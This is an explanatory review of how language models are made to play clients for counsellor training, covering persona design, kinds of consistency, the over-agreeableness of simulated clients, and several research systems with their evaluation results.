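# AI-simulated clients in mental-health training: realism, consistency and safety

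## How a language model is made to play a client

A simulated client is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) instructed to play a person who has come for counselling. Trainees write to it as they would to a client, and it answers in character. Developers have built simulated clients for counselling courses, medical schools and crisis lines, and researchers also use them to test chatbots that act as counsellors. People have played clients in training for decades, and what they do and how much they cost help explain much of what teachers hope to get from a language model.

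### Practising on people who pretend

Beginners need to practise counselling conversations many times and get quick feedback on each. Practising with real clients is risky because a vulnerable person may get bad care from someone who is still learning, as Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions*. Giving trainees only clients with mild problems only partly solves this. According to Tanana, Soma and colleagues (2019) in *Development and Evaluation of ClientBot*, the screening takes senior staff time, and some of those clients may still turn out to have severe problems. Feedback is also scarce because properly coding a recorded session can take four or five times as long as the session, so trainees mostly get general remarks long afterwards.

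Trainees can practise on each other, which is cheap and seems to work. *Cost-effectiveness of peer role play and standardized patients in undergraduate communication training* (Bosse, Nickel and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial that randomly assigned 69 medical students to rehearse difficult talks with the parents of sick children. They practised with either fellow students or standardised patients, who are people trained to play a patient for teaching or examination. Peer role-play took 112 hours of staff and actor time, compared with 172 for standardised patients. The 60-hour difference was the time actors spent in the training sessions. The peer group scored slightly higher in the final examination, 81.6% against 78.0%, mainly because its members better understood the parents' point of view, probably from having played the parents themselves. Trainees lose that experience when a machine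 plays the client, a drawback that enthusiasts for simulated clients tend to overlook.

The physician Howard Barrows introduced standardised patients in 1963, according to *Digital Standardized Patients* (Jia and Qi, 2026). Students surveyed for *Peer role-play and standardised patients in communication training* found them slightly more useful than peers, possibly because of their professional feedback. Standardised patients can also portray situations that a trainee would rarely meet. *Standardized patients in psychiatry* (Himmelbauer, Seitz and colleagues, 2018) describes training at the Medical University of Vienna in which the role-player takes on four patients in turn, including one who is depressed or suicidal and another with borderline personality disorder, and then joins the instructor in giving the student feedback.

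*Student self-reported communication skills, knowledge and confidence* reports that training with actors often costs twice as much as traditional clinical education, and that complete standardisation is hard to reach because so much depends on the individual actor. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that imitating a patient for long periods causes discomfort, and the profession has its own safety standards for role-players. *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision* (Kühne, Heinze and Weck, 2020) said that clinical psychology had recognised the method's advantages only in recent years, long after medicine.

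DeMasi, Li and Yu (2020) note in *A Multi-Persona Chatbot for Hotline Counselor Training* that suicide-prevention lines usually train newcomers by having experienced counsellors play the caller, which takes time they could spend answering real calls.

### From film clips to language models

A program called PARRY played a patient as early as 1972, but the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues built it to study paranoia, not to train clinicians. Later virtual patients for teaching ran on scripts. One example from 2015 is "Mrs. K", the refugee patient in *Innovative Training with Virtual Patients in Transcultural Psychiatry*. The user picked from a list of 148 questions, and the program showed the matching film clip. Every user of such a system meets the same patient, but the list removes the hardest part of an interview, which is thinking of the question.

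Tanana and colleagues' ClientBot let trainees type whatever they liked. It combined two small neural networks. The first, trained on film subtitles and 2,354 psychotherapy transcripts, produced the opening five replies because it was good at small talk. The second, trained only on the therapy transcripts, produced the later replies because it gave longer answers about problems and symptoms. Both networks produced "I don't know" so often that the developers had to limit how often they used it. The developers also blocked the first network from producing "I love you", which it had learned from the films.

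ClientBot did not play a specific person. DeMasi and colleagues tried to add a specific character in Crisisbot, which plays a visitor to a crisis chat line. For each conversation, the program based its character on one example conversation role-played by experienced counsellors. It classified the trainee's last move, such as greeting the visitor, naming a feeling or asking about risk, and looked up how the visitor in the example had answered a similar move. It then generated candidate sentences and chose between those and sentences copied from the example. Crowdworkers rated its coherence 3.93 out of 5, while five experienced counsellors rated it 1.87. One counsellor asked for personas and storylines that were "more defined and consistent". Five people is a very small sample, and the two groups used somewhat different interfaces, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about relying on laypeople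 to judge simulated clients.

Large language models fixed much of the incoherence, and a developer now needs a page of description instead of an archive of transcripts. Some simulations still use other methods. *Lilobot* (Grundmann, Al Owayyed and colleagues, 2025) simulates a bullied child for a Dutch children's helpline with an explicit model of the child's beliefs, desires and intentions.

### A basic system, step by step

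Here is a persona, the text that tells the model who the client is and what is wrong. The client is invented.

> Gareth is 41 and drives a delivery van. His wife left last spring. He is moderately depressed. He wakes at four most mornings, feels tired all day and has stopped playing football with his friends. He has no thoughts of suicide. He drinks four or five cans of beer most evenings, is ashamed of it, and admits it only to someone who has listened to him first. His sister made the appointment. He talks in short sentences and jokes when he is uncomfortable.

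Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues built Client101, a training website with one anxious and one depressed simulated client. They based the personas on case vignettes from a psychology textbook and British clinical guidelines, then revised the text over five sessions with a therapist. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2026) describes VirCo, a German system whose seven personas draw on documented email counselling and public forum posts. One persona, Lina, stopped using cannabis a week ago and lives with a husband who still smokes it.

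Along with the persona, the developer writes an instruction to stay in role, for example to answer only as Gareth, keep replies to a few sentences, give no advice and never mention being an AI. The model receives the persona and the instruction before the conversation starts, and the trainee normally doesn't see them.

The model also needs the conversation history, because in a basic system it keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Each time the trainee sends a message, the program gives the model the persona, the instruction and the whole exchange so far. If Gareth mentions two daughters in his third reply, he still has them in his tenth only because that line is still in the text. Long conversations can exceed what a model can take in, so Client101 stores past messages in a database and condenses the older ones into a summary. If the summary left out the daughters, the model could later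 play Gareth as a man with no children.

The model writes the client's reply one fragment of text at a time, choosing each at random from a range of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it chooses less likely fragments. Because of this randomness, asking the same simulated client the same question twice can produce different wording and, occasionally, different facts. More elaborate designs add a step before the reply, such as updating a hidden record of how much the client trusts the counsellor.

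Feedback is optional and best treated as a separate system from the simulated client. In Jia and Qi's prototype, a second AI program scores the finished conversation against a published communication checklist. VirCo lets students choose between comments from a trainer, fellow students and a language model. In Tanana and colleagues' trial of ClientBot, 151 people who were not therapists talked to the same simulated client, but only one group got immediate feedback. After the feedback stopped, that group still used 76% more reflections than the other, though no more open questions. The trial is good evidence for feedback but provides little evidence about whether the client was realistic.

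Open questions and reflections come up often in this field. An open question invites more than a yes or no, and a reflection summarises for the client what they have said. Both are standard in motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. The method suits problems like Gareth's drinking. It is also convenient for research because raters can count questions and reflections in a transcript.

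### Five things that "consistent" can mean

Developers often describe their simulated clients as consistent, but the word can refer to at least five properties, and a system can do well on one while failing another.

Profile adherence is whether what the client says and does fits the persona. Gareth fails if he says he is a teacher or teetotal. Wang and colleagues found that simulated clients kept to their assigned problems and symptoms better than to traits such as resistance towards the therapist. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern makes sense, since a trait has to affect every reply while a symptom only has to be mentioned.

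Stability is whether a simulated client remains the same person within a conversation and from one conversation to the next. Gareth's persona doesn't mention children. Suppose he tells one trainee on Monday that he has two daughters, and another on Tuesday that he has none. Neither answer contradicts the persona, so he passes on adherence but fails on stability. If the persona says he drinks and he tells every trainee that he never touches alcohol, he is stable but doesn't adhere to it. A change within a conversation counts as drift only if nothing in the conversation explains it, so a client who relaxes after twenty minutes of patient listening has not drifted.

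The third property, accuracy of severity, concerns how ill the client seems. For depression, this is usually measured with the PHQ-9, on which people rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The last symptom is thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Totals range from 0 to 27, with 5 to 9 counted as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe. The usual threshold for a likely diagnosis is 10. A similar questionnaire for eating disorders, the EDE-Q, covers dietary restraint and worries about eating, weight and body shape over the past 28 days. Its scores range from 0 to 6, and higher scores are worse.

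Suppose Gareth fills in the PHQ-9 and answers 2 to every item except the last, which he answers 0. His total of 16 falls in the moderately severe range, although his persona calls him moderately depressed. This error, called overshoot, is in the total, so a rater who checks adherence by comparing his statements with the persona one at a time may miss it. He does sleep badly, he is tired, and he has lost interest in football, as the persona says.

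Diversity is a property of the whole set of clients that a trainee meets, and it depends on how much clients with the same severity differ. *The Average Patient* (2026) measures this by taking pairs of people with the same total score, adding up the differences between their answers item by item, and averaging over many pairs. Suppose Gareth's total is 12, with threes for sleep and tiredness, twos for low mood and lost interest, and ones for feeling a failure and poor concentration. Another client also reaches 12, with threes for low mood, feeling a failure and poor concentration, a two for appetite and a one for tiredness. The two differ by 14 points, and a counsellor would have quite different conversations with them. If both clients instead had a little of nearly everything, the difference might be 4, whatever their names and jobs. Reading transcripts one at a time won't reveal this lack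 of diversity, because each client can be believable alone. Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem either. It may make a single persona less stable, and *The Average Patient* found that random noise can bring simulated answers up to the human amount of variation without making symptoms occur together as they do in real people.

The last property is responsiveness, which is whether the client reacts differently to skilled and unskilled counselling. Suppose one trainee asks Gareth what his evenings are like now and remarks that the house must be very quiet, while another asks straight away whether he drinks and tells him to stop. Gareth should tell only the first trainee about the beer. If he confesses to both, he may be faithful to every fact in his persona, stable and depressed to exactly the moderate degree specified, and still teach the second trainee that lecturing works. Telling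 the model to be difficult doesn't solve this. Sabour, NG and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAct*, object to clients with a fixed "resistant" style because they resist whether the therapist is empathic or dismissive. Responsiveness is arguably the most important property for teaching, and it is awkward to test because the tester has to vary the counsellor while keeping the client the same.

### Why simulated clients are so agreeable

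The most common complaint is that simulated clients are too nice. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts criticised a simulated client as overly agreeable, topically shallow and more grammatically polished than a person. Sabour and colleagues describe clients who disclose too readily, accept the therapist's reinterpretations without resistance, and resolve the core problem in one session.

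Part of the cause is how developers train these models. They first train a model on ordinary text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant that answers fully and clearly and goes along with reasonable requests. Gareth should instead give half an answer, make a joke, and leave the counsellor to work out the rest.

The best evidence on this point comes from outside counselling. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used about 344,000 real chatbot conversations to train a language model to write the human's side. The model matched real users better when it was built from a model without assistant training than from one with it. Among ordinary assistants, the better ones made worse simulated users. On a measure of how varied the opening messages were, real people scored 94%, the purpose-built model 95%, and GPT-4o, an assistant asked to play a user, 74%. The mechanism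 looks general, but the size of the effect may not carry over to counselling, because people asking for help with code or general questions are not people in distress.

*Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) blames the same bias, along with a shortage of examples. It argues that public collections of counselling conversations contain little resistance because privacy rules and ethical curation filter it out. Something similar may happen in fiction. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training weakens a model's ability to play villains and morally ambiguous characters. Gareth is not a villain, but he hides things and would rather be elsewhere, and a model trained towards candour and goodwill may struggle to keep that up.

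Sabour and colleagues point to the design instead. A basic system gives the model the whole persona at once, so the four cans of beer are as available to it as the van, and only a sentence of instruction keeps it from mentioning them. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different repairs, and a developer who only rewrites the prompt is assuming that the training matters less.

### Who could be harmed

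What follows is a set of possible routes to harm, not a list of things that researchers have seen happen.

A trainee who practises on clients who open up at the first kind word may become more confident than competent, and may never learn to sit through a silence. Liu and colleagues worry that compliant clients leave counsellors underprepared. This is plausible, but they scored the simulator and the chatbots that talk to it, and did not follow trainees into practice. An unresponsive client could do less obvious harm if a trainee does the right thing, sees no response and stops doing it.

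Unrealistic simulated clients could also harm the real clients a trainee later sees. One of the 30 simulated patients in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) is Katrina, who is 24 and has thoughts of suicide. Her persona has her play down how serious they are and open up only gradually. The value of the exercise depends on that reluctance. If the model announced the suicidal thoughts at the first question, students would get no practice in asking follow-up questions, and the harm would fall on a real client whose "I'm fine" they believed. A trainee who learned what moderate depression looks like from exaggerated cases might think a real client with moderate depression was barely ill. And if all the simulated clients show depression in the same way, trainees can more easily miss it in a client who shows it differently.

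Developers also use simulated clients to test AI counsellors, and an agreeable client makes the test easier. When Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o on coding and mathematics, it solved 74.6% of problems with a simulated user played by a prompted assistant model, and 57.4% with one that behaved more like a person. If counselling works the same way, an AI counsellor could pass its tests on clients who volunteer everything, then work unsupervised with people who don't and who may never meet a human counsellor.

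## Methods for keeping a simulated client in character

Most methods that researchers have tried change what the language model receives before each reply, rather than the model itself. *PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) combines 16 published simulators in one piece of software. Only one, Eeyore, uses a model that was trained further, in this case to play depressed patients. The other 15 rely on instructions, and many add steps that determine what the client feels or is willing to say before the model writes a reply. Developers usually test whether these steps help by asking experts or another language model to rate the conversations.

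### Four ways to be inconsistent

*Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of earlier simulated clients into four kinds. Gareth can illustrate all four if we add a few details to his persona. He would like to be fit enough for football again, believes that only beer gets him to sleep, and would agree to drink only at weekends. His receptivity, meaning how open he is to the counsellor's views and suggestions, is 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

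A simulated client who drinks can be inconsistent in four ways, each of which makes him easier to help than he should be. His motivation is inconsistent if he decides to cut down because the counsellor brings up his liver. His beliefs are inconsistent if he volunteers that drink ruins his sleep, his plan if he happily agrees to join a support group, and his receptivity if he thanks the counsellor for every suggestion.

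Yang and colleagues' remedy was to give the client a state of mind that changes during the session. They took the states from the transtheoretical model, a psychological account of how people change their habits. In precontemplation, the client doesn't accept that there is a problem. In contemplation, he accepts it but has mixed feelings about changing, and in preparation he is ready to discuss a plan. The full model also has stages for acting on the plan and keeping it up. Because motivational interviewing matters most before those stages, the simulation replaces them with a termination state, in which the client ends the conversation.

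After each message from the counsellor, four modules run in turn.

The state transition module checks whether the client, Gareth, should move to the next stage. He leaves precontemplation only when the counsellor mentions football, which is his motivation. He leaves contemplation once the counsellor has dealt with his belief about sleep, and preparation once they have discussed limiting his drinking to weekends. He can't return to an earlier stage.

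The action selection module picks the type of reply. In any of the first three states, the client can give information or engage politely. In precontemplation, he can also deny the problem, downplay it or blame something else. In contemplation, he can hesitate, doubt that change would work or acknowledge its benefits, and in preparation, he can reject a plan, accept one or propose his own.

The probability of each action comes from two sources. A language model estimates which actions would suit the conversation so far. The program also looks up how often clients in the same state, with the same receptivity, took each action in recorded sessions. It then averages the two:

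P(a) = ½ × [P_context(a) + P_sessions(a | s, r)]

Here a is an action, s is the client's state and r is his receptivity. The program uses these probabilities to draw one action at random from those that belong to the current state.

If an action needs facts from the profile, as blame does but denial does not, the information selection module finds a relevant item. The response generation module then passes the state, the action and any selected item to the language model, which writes the reply.

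### One turn, with numbers

Suppose the counsellor says, "Four or five cans a night will damage your liver. Have you thought about stopping?" Football hasn't come up, so Gareth stays in precontemplation. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Action | From context | From recorded sessions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give information | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Engage politely | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
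| Deny | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Downplay | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Blame | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The language model alone would give Gareth, a simulated client, a 20% chance of resisting by denying, downplaying or blaming. Clients like him resisted 60% of the time in the recorded sessions, so averaging the two figures gives him a 40% chance. If the random draw selects blame, the information selection module finds that his wife left last spring, and the language model writes, "You try getting to sleep in that house without one."

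The example also shows a limit of the rule. If the model leans heavily towards cooperation, averaging removes only half of that lean. The equal weights are convenient, but counselling theory doesn't require them.

A more serious weakness for teaching is that the state transition module checks for a mention of the client's motivation, however the counsellor brings it up. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the counsellor argues that drinking less would make the client's workouts more effective. The client then moves to contemplation and says they are "definitely motivated" to change. The counsellor has succeeded with a kind of persuasion that motivational interviewing teaches counsellors to avoid.

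### How the design performed

The recorded sessions came from AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 transcripts of videos that demonstrate motivational interviewing. Yang and colleagues chose 86 clients from the videos that show good counselling. GPT-4 wrote a profile of each client and labelled the state and action in each of their utterances. Two annotators checked the output and judged 87% of states, 85% of actions and 80% of receptivity scores correct. The people in the videos are mostly actors, so the second half of the formula reflects how actors portray the clients of skilled counsellors. Real clients talking to a beginner may behave quite differently.

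The test compared the full system with four simpler ones. The first received only the client's problem, such as drinking. The second received the transcript of a session with the same client, the third received the profile, and the fourth received the profile and a description of every action but had no states. Each system played each client three times with the same simulated counsellor, for 258 sessions per system. GPT-4 then wrote a new profile from each session and checked it against the original. The first four columns below give the percentage of sessions in which the two profiles matched. The last column gives the correlation between the original and simulated clients' receptivity, where 1 is perfect.

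| System | Persona | Motivation | Beliefs | Plans | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 9.0 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 9.3 | −0.31 |
| Example session | 53.7 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 0.25 |
| Profile | 62.0 | 53.4 | 67.2 | 54.7 | 0.31 |
| Profile and actions | 67.1 | 55.3 | 68.6 | 57.2 | 0.33 |
| Yang and colleagues | 70.6 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 68.5 | 0.58 |

The full system gained most on motivation and plans, which the state transition module checks directly. It beat the best simpler system by only about three points on persona and beliefs.

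Its clients were also harder to persuade. Within 20 turns, 69% of them had become motivated to change, compared with at least 94% for every other system and 48% in AnnoMI. Its mix of actions was the closest to AnnoMI's, partly because the program draws on AnnoMI's frequencies when it picks an action. A better language model did not remove the need for the full system's extra components. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o raised the receptivity correlation only from 0.33 to 0.35 for the profile-and-actions system, but from 0.58 to 0.66 for the full system.

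Four of the co-authors then rated sessions based on six of the clients from 1 to 5 for consistency with the profile and for realism. Three of these raters had postgraduate degrees in counselling and the fourth was a psychology student.

| System | Persona | Beliefs | Motivation | Plans | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 2.61 | 2.00 | 2.61 | 1.56 | 2.38 |
| Profile and actions | 2.65 | 2.22 | 2.78 | 1.56 | 2.50 |
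| Yang and colleagues | 3.33 | 2.89 | 3.00 | 2.27 | 3.16 |
| Original AnnoMI session | 4.72 | 4.67 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 4.72 |

The full system again scored highest, but its marks are mediocre, and 2.27 for plans is poor. The experts saw only a small gain on motivation, where GPT-4 had found the largest gain. Co-authors are not ideal judges of their own system, and six clients are too few to show whether the experts or GPT-4 were right.

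The most convincing result comes from a test of receptivity, in which the researchers ran four clients at low, middle and high settings and experts rated how receptive each seemed. The full system's clients scored 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3. Clients from the profile-and-actions system scored 5.0, 4.3 and 5.0, so clients instructed to be closed came across as completely open. The test was small, but such a large difference is hard to attribute to the choice of raters.

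### Building a client from his beliefs

*Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) focuses on what the client thinks. It is based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the links between people's thoughts, feelings and actions. CBT therapists learn to sum up a client in a diagram with eight parts. In Gareth's diagram, the relevant history is the separation. His core belief is that he is unlovable, which leads to an intermediate belief that anyone who sees him struggling will leave. His coping strategies are joking and drinking. The other four parts describe one moment. A friend texts about Saturday's match (the situation), and Gareth thinks "he's only asking out of pity" (the automatic thought), feels ashamed (the emotion) and doesn't answer (the behaviour).

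Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 of these diagrams for invented patients, using summaries of therapy transcripts for inspiration. GPT-4 receives one diagram and instructions for one of six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, tangential or overly agreeable. The trainee talks to the simulated patient, fills in a blank diagram and compares it with the original. Adherence to the profile matters more here than in most systems because the trainee's work is checked against the same diagram that defines the patient.

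Twenty practitioners compared Patient-Ψ with a baseline in which GPT-4 played a patient from a general description of depression or anxiety. On a scale where 2 means Patient-Ψ was much closer to real patients and −2 means the baseline was, Patient-Ψ averaged 1.3 overall. It scored 1.3 for conversational style, 1.1 for emotional states and 0.6 for unhelpful patterns of thought. The style instructions may therefore have added more realism than the diagrams, though the study didn't test them separately. One practitioner said talking to the baseline was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". The practitioners judged 97% of the simulated patients to be at least moderately accurate to their diagrams. Thirteen trainees also preferred Patient-Ψ, but they were reporting how much they felt they had learned after two sessions.

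The experts' comments showed a conflict between adherence and realism. One wanted the simulated patients to use more emotion words because trainees can't see their faces. Another, who works with people from prisons, said that they tend not to use feeling words at all. If Gareth says outright that he is ashamed, the diagram is easy to complete, but he no longer sounds like himself.

### Turning criticism into rules

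Experts often know that a reply is wrong without knowing how to write an instruction that would prevent it. In *Roleplay-doh*, Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024) built a tool to help with this. The counsellor chats with the simulated patient and comments on its replies or rewrites them, and a language model turns each comment into a general rule. If Gareth answered a compliment with "Thank you, that means a lot", the counsellor might comment that he would never say that, and the model might produce the rule "When the counsellor praises you, make a joke of it and keep it short."

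GPT-4 had trouble following the rules. In a pilot, four of the researchers examined 276 replies and found that 55 (20%) broke a rule or didn't fit the conversation. The model made mistakes when there were many rules or when one rule contained several requirements. It also applied some rules at the wrong moment, in one case saying "Hi" in the middle of a conversation.

The researchers therefore added a check before each reply reaches the counsellor. The program splits every rule into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the reply short?", and adds a few of its own about coherence. It then drops the questions that don't apply, such as the one about joking when nobody has praised Gareth. If the answer to any remaining question is no, the model rewrites the reply. On 40 turns chosen because GPT-4 had made mistakes, counsellors found that the check improved rule-following in 35% of cases and worsened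 it in 5%. The rest were ties, so many of the errors probably remained.

In the main study, 25 counsellors each recreated a difficult case from their own past, once with only a written description and once with rules added. Some described the patient as "reluctant" or "not talkative", but the simulated patient was neither. Adding rules raised the counsellors' ratings of authenticity from 5.24 to 6.04 out of 7, and their ratings of how well the simulated patient reproduced the difficult parts of the case from 4.52 to 5.52.

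These counsellors knew which version contained their rules. When five of them later judged transcripts without knowing which version was which, they still rated the patients with rules as more authentic, but the gain shrank to 0.31. They rated how much the patients challenged the counsellor at only 2.13 out of 7 without the rules and 0.22 higher with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

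The rules also contradicted each other. Counsellors told 14 of the patients to be concise and nine to be disorganised and conflicted. They told 12 to ask for advice and three not to look for solutions. The counsellors were remembering different people, so none of them was necessarily wrong. But if a course uses one counsellor's rules for all its simulated clients, they will all reflect that counsellor's idea of a client.

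### Keeping secrets from the model

All three systems give the language model the client's whole profile from the start. Even Yang and colleagues' information selection module, which picks out one item, leaves the others visible to the model. PatientAct instead withholds most of the profile until the client trusts the counsellor.

The profile follows a clinical scheme called the five Ps: the presenting problem, what precipitated it, what predisposed the person to it, what perpetuates it and what protects them. The model always has the basic facts and the current concern. The program stores the rest as separate items, each with a minimum level of trust on a scale from 1 to 4. Trust starts at 2.5 and can rise or fall by 0.25 or 0.5 after each exchange.

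Suppose Gareth will disclose his drinking only at a trust level of 3. If the counsellor asks about alcohol in the first minute, the program doesn't retrieve that item and signals only that the subject is uncomfortable. It then selects one of seven emotional reactions, such as feeling challenged or understood, and one of eight behaviours. If the behaviour is resistance, it also selects a form, such as saying very little, changing the subject or becoming defensive. After two exchanges that each add 0.25, Gareth can mention the beer if the subject comes up again. A client whose profile makes him wary of closeness gains trust more slowly and loses it when pushed. Unlike Yang and colleagues' rule for changing states, this method takes the counsellor's manner into account.

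Sabour and colleagues compared PatientAct with three other systems on cases of depression and anxiety, all running on GPT-4o. Ten annotators with a background in psychology rated 80 conversations without knowing which system had produced them. PatientAct scored 4.15 out of 5 for realism and Patient-Ψ 3.52. AnnaAgent, which adjusts the client's emotions during the session, scored 3.37. Yang and colleagues' system scored 2.83, and it ranked last on four of the five measures but second on the quality of its resistance. In one session it kept repeating thanks and goodbyes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this system because its states describe people deciding whether to change a habit, and the simulated therapist was told not to push for a resolution.

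The researchers also removed parts of PatientAct one at a time. When they put the whole profile back into the model's instructions, the resistance rating fell from 3.82 to 2.78 and the realism rating from 4.15 to 3.27. This is the best evidence so far that simulated clients are agreeable partly because the model is given the whole profile at once. Both versions used the same language model, so assistant training can't explain the difference, though it may well explain why models tend to reveal information in the profile that the client is supposed to withhold.

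Sabour and colleagues conclude instead that a detailed profile matters more than the mechanisms around it, because Patient-Ψ, whose profile never changes, beat two systems with changing states. But their own experiment suggests otherwise, since PatientAct scored lower for realism than Patient-Ψ even with its detailed profile intact and nothing hidden.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, apply the same idea to people who smoke. Their client, Evoke-Sim, reveals at most one new item per turn, and only if the counsellor asks for that kind of information. If the counsellor asks about three or more kinds at once, it reveals nothing new. The client refuses to answer or defends smoking if the counsellor becomes confrontational, and ends the session if the counsellor keeps pressing for a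 commitment too early. A lecture would set Evoke-Sim back, although it would move Yang and colleagues' client forward.

Evoke-Sim disclosed less information prematurely than a simulated client whose model had the full profile. Both used GPT-5.2, which is much newer than the models in the other studies, so progress in language models has not eliminated premature disclosure.

Besides hiding information, developers can constrain the model with rules. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes PUPPET, in which experts set the rules for how the client's mental state changes in CBT, motivational interviewing and crisis calls.

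### Borrowing the behaviour of real clients

*PsyCLIENT* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases each simulated client on a real counselling session instead of modelling the client's mind. It uses 324 sessions in Chinese, in which each client message is labelled with what the client is doing, such as giving information, confirming or defending. Each simulation pairs an invented profile with the sequence of labels from one session. At each turn, the model receives the label and the anonymised content of the real client's message at that point, and adapts them to the profile. Pairing 120 profiles with the 324 sessions gives 38,880 possible clients.

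Twenty counsellors rated the authenticity of these clients at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.50 for clients with only a profile. Adding only the behaviour labels to the profile raised the rating to 5.11, while adding only the content raised it to 4.82. Labels showing when a real person hesitated or pushed back apparently helped the model more than a record of what that person had said. In a separate test, 24 counsellors read five-turn excerpts and judged whether the client was human. They recognised PsyCLIENT as artificial about 5% of the time.

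With this method, if the real client became defensive in the twelfth message, the simulated one will too, whether the trainee has been clumsy or kind. The instructions allow the simulated client to depart from the sequence only when the counsellor's question requires a different kind of answer. Qiu and colleagues present the fixed script as a strength because every student faces the same challenge, as in a medical examination with standardised patients. That argument is reasonable for examinations, but for practice the fixed script is a serious drawback, because the client can pass for human yet responds very little to how the trainee behaves.

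### What raters can and can't tell

Expert raters are good at catching faults visible in the text, such as a client who talks like a therapist or reveals everything at once. When raters don't know which version they are reading, as in the PatientAct study, their scores can also show which part of a design makes a difference.

The absolute scores mean much less. Yang and colleagues' experts gave the original AnnoMI clients 4.72 out of 5 for realism, though most of those clients were actors. Experts rate how well a client matches their idea of a client, and a good performance may match it better than an awkward real person would. Their ideas also differ. PatientAct's raters agreed only moderately with each other, and the prison worker who commented on Patient-Ψ would presumably mark down a client whom a colleague found convincing. A realistic but unusual client could therefore lose marks, and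 revising a client until every expert is satisfied may produce a stereotype.

Ratings of single conversations can't show whether simulated clients lack diversity. PatientAct's annotators rated diversity at 4.2 out of 5, but they had read 12 written profiles each and had no set of real patients to compare them with.

Most of these studies also pair the client with only one kind of counsellor. In PatientHub, Sabour and colleagues ran several simulators with a competent CBT therapist and then with a cold, dismissive one. With the competent therapist, all of them scored between 3.7 and 4.0 for factual consistency. With the dismissive one, Patient-Ψ stayed at 3.86 but MindVoyager fell to 2.72. CARS, the only simulator that could end a session itself, left after an average of about five of the 15 turns. The consistency scores need some caution because a language model produced them, but the number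 of turns before CARS left is a direct count.

A language model can score hundreds of conversations cheaply, and it judges content fairly well but realism badly. When GPT-4 had to pick from five options the belief, situation or behaviour that a Patient-Ψ conversation reflected, it was right 84% to 97% of the time. But both GPT-4 and Llama 3 rated the plain GPT-4 patient as more realistic than Patient-Ψ, the reverse of what the experts thought. *PSI-Bench* (2026) warns that model judges can contradict experts, but it cites Patient-Ψ for this, so the warning is not separate evidence.

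In the PatientAct study, human raters and a model judge, GPT-5.4, compared the full system with a version that lacked the steps for choosing the client's reaction and behaviour. The human raters preferred the full system on all five measures, but the model judge preferred the reduced version on all five. A developer who trusted the model judge would have removed steps that worked.

One explanation is that the judge and the client share the same faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge based on GPT may give high scores to text with errors that GPT models systematically fail to recognise. For this reason, the PatientHub comparison used a judge from Anthropic to score clients that mostly ran on an OpenAI model. This precaution is sensible but may not be enough, because Meta's Llama 3 made the same mistake about Patient-Ψ as GPT-4 did. If assistant training teaches models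 from every company to prefer clear, complete and cooperative answers, any of them may give a simulated client high scores for the habits that make it unrealistic.

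## Tests of whether the client stays the same person

One conversation can't show whether Gareth, our invented van driver, would give the same answers tomorrow or still sound depressed half an hour later. To test this, researchers have to run the same simulated client many times, talk to it for longer, or say things to it that no sensible counsellor would say. The most informative of these experiments found that a simulated client can be almost perfectly consistent from one run to the next and still be far too ill.

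### Strange messages for VirCo

Rudolph and colleagues wrote 164 test cases for VirCo's seven personas. Each case is a conversation that ends with a counsellor's message, and the simulated client has to reply. In 65 cases the counsellor asks about the persona, sometimes about details the description doesn't specify. Another 45 test coherence, for example by repeating an earlier question or asking "Can you explain that in more detail?" The other 54 contain unexpected input. One counsellor asks for the longest river in the world, one suggests that a mother lock her son in until he tells the truth, and one tells the client not to waste their time. Some messages are very long, poetic or full of noise.

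Three human raters and GPT-4 scored replies from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, separately for fit with the conversation and fit with the persona. They used 0 for a fit, 1 for a partial fit and 2 for no fit. The table gives the percentage of replies each rater scored 0.

| Rater | Fits the conversation | Fits the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 85.4 | 87.8 |
| Human 2 | 95.1 | 90.2 |
| Human 3 | 88.4 | 80.5 |
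| GPT-4 | 69.5 | 65.9 |

GPT-4 was harsher than the human raters mainly because it penalised the client for the counsellor's behaviour. When the counsellor was rude or gave unethical advice, GPT-4 often scored the client's reply 2, however sensible it was. In an earlier test without such messages, GPT-4 and the human raters had largely agreed.

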